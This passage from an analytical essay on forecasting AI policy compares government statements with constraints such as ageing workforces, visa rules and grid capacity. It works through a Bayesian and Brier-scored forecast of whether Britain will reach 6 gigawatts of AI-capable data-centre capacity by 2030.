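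Ageing and robot use might be linked for some other reason. For example, a country with many robots and high wages might attract young immigrants, which would slow its ageing. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the ageing predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1984, since robots bought in 2010 cannot have changed births in 1960. The effect was slightly larger. They also found the effect for other automated machines, but not for computers or hand-operated machine tools, which do not replace manual workers in the same way.

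This evidence supports a forecast that manufacturers in ageing countries will buy more robots, and perhaps more of the AI that controls them. It is much weaker evidence about generative AI, which mostly does office work. Japan is not among the 60 countries because the way its robots were counted changed in 2000. Other factors account for the remaining 65% or so of the variation.

The study measures what companies buy, so it does not show how governments write AI laws. A government that wants more automation could reasonably relax its rules so that companies experiment more, or tighten them so that worried people trust the technology enough to use it. Governments can also respond to a labour shortage without AI, for example by admitting more foreign workers. Japan had about 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024, a record at the time.

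### South Korea: older sooner, but stricter

If a shrinking workforce led to permissive AI laws, South Korea's should be among the most permissive. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that South Korea was ageing faster and adopting more robots than any other country in their sample. Its fertility rate in 2024 was 0.75 children per woman, far below the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable.

South Korea's parliament nevertheless passed an AI law with binding duties in December 2024, five months before Japan's. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Providers of "high-impact" systems, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks and provide human oversight. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

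The contrast between the Japanese and South Korean laws is real but smaller than it looks. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the South Korean law also promotes the industry, as Japan's does. Both laws are gentler than the EU's AI Act, which allows much larger fines. But ageing does not separate the strict from the permissive in these cases, because Germany is also ageing quickly and its companies come under the EU Act. Three or four countries are too few to detect a weak effect.

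### The H-1B fee: a shortage by choice

A government can also make its own shortage of talent worse. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Technology companies hire foreign engineers through the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. On 19 September President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they wanted to bring from abroad, up from a few thousand dollars. The order was to last a year unless he extended it.

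A forecaster who combined that goal with the shortage of AI specialists would have expected Washington to make such visas easier to get. Trump's statements about the visas could have supported a forecast of either outcome. He had suspended many new H-1B entries in 2020, but in December 2024 he said that he had always liked the visas. The order gave a different goal, to stop employers from replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers.

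Official statements were unreliable even after the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told reporters that companies would pay the fee every year, but the White House said the next day that they would pay it once. Officials later said it generally did not apply to people already in the United States who were switching from another visa, such as foreign students. The rule therefore limited recruitment from abroad much more than hiring from American universities.

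Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 is similar. In both cases, a government that wanted to lead in AI also had another goal, and for that goal it kept out something its companies needed. Counting engineers or chips shows how much harm such a choice will do, but not whether the government will accept that harm.

### How the forecasts did in Japan

Japan's official statements suggested strict AI rules in early 2024 and light ones by February 2025. Throughout that period, the labour data suggested that the government would want more AI, and the debt suggested that it would struggle to pay for it. Parliament then passed a law to promote AI that carries no penalties, and ministers kept their spending plans. The government is now preparing binding duties for the most powerful systems.

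Both kinds of evidence correctly predicted that Japan would promote AI, as it has throughout. This is only weak evidence that labour data can predict policy, because many governments without a shrinking workforce promote AI too. The labour data were more useful for predicting where Takaichi would direct investment.

Official statements did better on commitment, but only the late ones. The law closely followed the panel's report, which appeared less than four months before the vote. The statements of early 2024 would have misled anyone forecasting the 2025 law. In 2026, the July plan's promise to review the law was the best early warning of penalties, and figures for workers or debt would have given no such warning.

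The government met its own legal timetable. It brought the whole law into force by 1 September 2025, according to the OECD, and adopted the Basic Plan that December. Getting people to use AI is harder. The workplace survey dates from July 2025, which is too early to judge the law but provides a baseline. If AI use in care homes and haulage firms is still near 9% and 12% in a few years, neither the goal of being the easiest country for AI nor the shortage of workers will have been a good predictor of AI use there.

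## Making a forecast from both kinds of evidence

Nobody will know for several years whether Japan has become the easiest country in which to use AI. A forecaster can still commit to a probability now, using both the government's statements and the constraint data. The usual starting point is a base rate, such as the 61% of election pledges that governing parties at least partly fulfil. New evidence then moves the estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

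posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it will happen divided by the chance that it won't. Prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event won't.

Suppose a pledge starts with a 61% chance of being kept, which is odds of 0.61 ÷ 0.39, or about 1.56, and the next budget funds it. Assume, for illustration, that budgets fund 80% of the pledges governments go on to keep and 20% of those they go on to break. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, so the odds rise to about 6.3 and the chance to 86%. If the budget had left the money out, as the British science department says happened with the Edinburgh supercomputer, the ratio would be 1/4 and the chance would fall to 28%.

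A ratio of 1 changes nothing. A speech that any government would give, whatever it intended, has a ratio close to 1.

The Brier score measures how accurate probability forecasts were. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they really believe. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed the score in 1950, added up the squared differences for both possible outcomes, so some tournaments publish scores twice as large.

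### Statistical baselines and expert judgement

Research on forecasting mostly supports starting from a base rate. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared predictions by formulas and by professionals, mostly about health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

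In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock scored political forecasts that 284 experts had made over many years. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, beat most of them. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on several, which is a reason not to rely on constraints alone. In a 2023 study by Grossmann and colleagues, teams of social scientists predicted a year of monthly changes in measures such as life satisfaction and political polarisation, and on average did no better than simple statistical models.

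People can learn to use baselines. In tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, less than an hour of training in base rates and other topics improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

Baselines fail when the future stops resembling the past, as has already happened with AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score.

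That question was about what AI could do, and scored forecasts of AI policy from 2025 and 2026 are much scarcer, partly because people who predict policy rarely give a number. In July 2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that Britain was "unlikely" to reach its target of 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 at the current pace of construction. Nobody can score that without deciding whether "unlikely" meant 5% or 40%. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent ran into this problem in 1951 when he asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

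### A British question that can be settled

The 6-gigawatt figure also needs a clearer definition before anyone can score a forecast of it. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the science department, DSIT, forecast that the country "will need at least 6GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030". Ministers could later argue that this was a forecast of need and not a target they could miss. But the evidence DSIT published alongside it came closer to a promise, describing growth zones as the groundwork for delivering at least 6 gigawatts by 2030, so it is reasonable to treat the figure as a goal.

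It is less clear what the 6 gigawatts include. DSIT called 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity a threefold increase on today's total, but that total includes data centres that cannot run AI chips efficiently. In *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) describe a need for about 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, without specifying that it must be AI-capable.

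The forecast also depends on how power is counted. Some sources count only the power that computers use, while others count everything a site may draw, including cooling. At the limit in the government's Data Centre Covenant, sites with 6 gigawatts of computers would draw up to 7.8 gigawatts in total. Counting the power that sites actually use would be an even stricter test, because data centres take about seven years on average to reach full demand, according to evidence that NESO, the grid operator, gave to MPs.

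The question can be settled if it asks whether UK data centres suitable for AI will have at least 6 gigawatts of connected capacity on 31 December 2030. Connected capacity means the most power that finished sites may draw. A data hall is suitable if it can power and cool racks of 40 kilowatts or more, an illustrative threshold well below the roughly 100 kilowatts of today's most demanding AI racks. The first official estimate published in 2031 decides the answer. If that estimate has no separate figure for AI but puts the total for all data centres below 6 gigawatts, the answer is still no.

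### A forecast from the stated goal

British parties governing alone have at least partly fulfilled 86% of their pledges. Partial fulfilment is not enough here, since 4 gigawatts would be a miss. The British figure does not separate full from partial fulfilment, but Irish governing parties fully kept 32% of their pledges and at least partly kept 45%, a ratio of 0.71. Applying that ratio to Britain is an illustrative assumption:

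0.86 × 0.71 ≈ 0.61

This gives a forecast of about 60%, which is on the high side because a general election is due by August 2029 and another government may be in office when the deadline arrives. However, the Starmer government, which published the goal, left office in 2026, and its successor repeated the figure that October.

### A forecast from connection dates and build times

DSIT published projections that cast doubt on its goal at the same time as the goal itself. It had asked the consultancy McKinsey to project Britain's data-centre capacity, and it printed the results in the evidence annex to the Roadmap (DSIT, 2025). McKinsey expected a total of 3.3 gigawatts in 2030. In a more optimistic scenario, in which grid-connection delays end, it projected 5.3 gigawatts, of which 3.2 would suit AI. Even in that scenario, AI capacity would not reach 6 gigawatts until 2035.

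Two later estimates are also below 6. The grid operator, NESO, gave MPs its range in evidence submitted in 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Data dive* combined a register of energy certificates with planning applications.

| Estimate for 2030 | What it counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's expected case, in DSIT | All data centres, computers' power only | 3.3 |
| McKinsey's medium scenario, in DSIT | The same, if connection delays end | 5.3 |
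| Computer Weekly | Existing sites and those with planning consent | 4.9 |
| NESO | All connected sites in Great Britain | 5.2 (range 3.7 to 6.3) |

Computer Weekly had to estimate many sites' power from their floor area, so its total is rough. Adding projects that still lacked planning consent would bring it to about 6.2 gigawatts, but those projects would need to be approved quickly enough to start building in 2027, because Computer Weekly assumes that a data centre takes three years to build.

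According to Campbell, 8.2 gigawatts of data centres have connection dates by 2030. McKinsey put AI-capable capacity at 0.5 gigawatts in 2025, so Britain needs about 5.5 more. Two-thirds of everything scheduled would have to open on time and be suitable for AI, which is a lot to expect. NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026), a survey of projects in the queue, found that only 32% of data-centre projects had secured a customer, and many of the others were waiting for a firm connection date before signing one.

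NESO's forecast and range give a simple way to turn this into a probability. If, for illustration, the possible outcomes follow a bell curve centred on the forecast of 5.2 gigawatts and about 80% of them fall inside the range, the standard deviation is about 1 gigawatt. The chance that all data centres together reach 6 gigawatts is then about 21%.

The question asks only about AI capacity, which is 60% of the total in McKinsey's medium scenario. Even if the share were 80%, the total would have to reach 7.5 gigawatts, which has about a 1% chance under the curve. A bell curve fitted to one organisation's range understates the chance of extreme outcomes, so 3% is a safer forecast from the constraints.

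### Combining them without counting twice

Start from the statement forecast of 60%, which is odds of 1.5. The new evidence is that published estimates for 2030 fall well short of 6 gigawatts of AI capacity. Suppose that a forecaster would see such low estimates in 5% of cases where a country went on to meet its goal, and in 80% of cases where it missed. These two numbers are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 1/16:

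1.5 × 1/16 ≈ 0.094, a probability of about 9%

The answer depends on the assumptions, so a forecaster should try others. A starting probability of 30% gives about 3%. The original 60% with a weaker likelihood ratio of 1/5 gives 23%. Both are well below the 60% estimated from the record of pledges alone.

The estimates from McKinsey, NESO and Computer Weekly are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because they describe many of the same projects and McKinsey used NESO's scenarios as an input when it judged how much power would be available. Applying the ratio once for each estimate would leave odds of about 1 in 2,700, which is far too confident. The scheduled connection dates overlap with the estimates too, since NESO's forecast draws on the same queue.

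Statements can be double-counted in the same way. When the Treasury repeated the 6-gigawatt figure in October 2026, it added little to what DSIT had announced in 2025. The Covenant's offer to reserve grid capacity for strategic sites is new evidence, because ministers proposed it after NESO made its 2025 forecast. With an illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.5, the offer raises the forecast from 9% to about 12%. The forecaster would also have to count the bad news since 2025, such as Microsoft's withdrawal from the Essex site.

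### Scoring the three forecasts

The table gives the Brier score that each forecast would earn, leaving out the adjustment for the Covenant.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if Britain meets the goal | Score if it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal and pledge record | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Connection dates and build times | 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Both | 9% | 0.83 | 0.008 |

If Britain misses the goal, the constraint forecast scores best, but only by 0.007. If Britain meets it, the statement forecast scores best by a wide margin, and the combined forecast scores 0.11 better than the constraint forecast.

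One result will not show which method is better. Suppose a forecaster faces many similar questions, each with a true chance of 9%. The combined method would have an average score of 0.082 and the constraint method 0.086, and it would take several hundred questions to distinguish that difference from luck. The statement method would average 0.34, and about five questions would be enough to show that it is worse. Scoring can therefore quickly identify a forecaster who ignores constraints on delivery, but it cannot easily settle how much weight to give a statement once the constraints are in the forecast.

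### Objections

People remember Project Independence because it failed and the Messmer plan because it built many reactors, so an analyst who picks famous cases is partly choosing them by their outcome. The analyst also decides with hindsight what the statements implied, which leaves more room for bias.

This objection holds for any comparison of past cases, however carefully they are scored. The remedy is to choose questions by a rule before the answers exist, such as forecasting every dated, measurable goal in one document. In the Roadmap, DSIT also aimed to have the new Edinburgh computer running in 2027 and, by 2030, to expand public AI computing from 21 to 420 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second) and have at least one growth zone above 1 gigawatt.

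These goals should not all get the same probability. The government has committed over £1 billion to the public expansion and can buy the machines itself, but it cannot order a company to fill a gigawatt site. Elsham in Lincolnshire, the only single project of that size in Computer Weekly's data, is not due to reach 1 gigawatt until 2037. Anyone who forecasts the whole set risks being too optimistic about some goals and too pessimistic about others.

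The method is too vague if "constraint" can mean anything that stops a government, because it can then explain any outcome. An analyst who expected a chip shortage to make Beijing import Nvidia's H200 could say afterwards that the real constraint was fear of depending on foreign chips. If, as Gallo argues, a limit matters only relative to a goal, the analyst could also explain away a failed forecast by changing the assumed goal.

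Forecasters can prevent this by listing the constraints in advance, with a measure and a threshold for each, and treating everything else as politics. For the British question, the electricity entry might read "less than 5.5 gigawatts of suitable projects connected between 2026 and 2030". They should also record why they expect the outcome they predict. If Britain misses the goal because companies did not want the capacity, a forecaster who predicted a miss because of the grid was right for the wrong reason, and the Brier score alone would not show that. For official statements, they should record the document and the exact sentence, so that nobody can later swap a firm goal for a vague one.

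Grid capacity and working-age populations change over years, while governments announce decisions on particular days. Ireland's queue of data centres equalled about 36% of peak demand in both 2016 and 2021, but there was a freeze only in 2021.

Slow-moving data can help forecasters estimate the yearly chance of a decision, but not its date. Suppose a strained grid gives a 15% chance of new restrictions each year. The chance over five years is then 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Draft rules, votes and budgets can raise or lower the estimate for a particular month, as the New York legislature's vote did 40 days before the governor's pause. Sudden events such as the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive will still surprise forecasters.

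The forecaster should also set the dates for updating in advance, because otherwise it is easy to revise only when the news is welcome. For the British question, the key date is the end of 2027, three years before the deadline. With a three-year build time, a data centre that has not started construction by then will open too late to count. If builders have started on 5 gigawatts or more, the 9% forecast will have been much too low. If they have started on 2 gigawatts, the forecast should fall close to zero.
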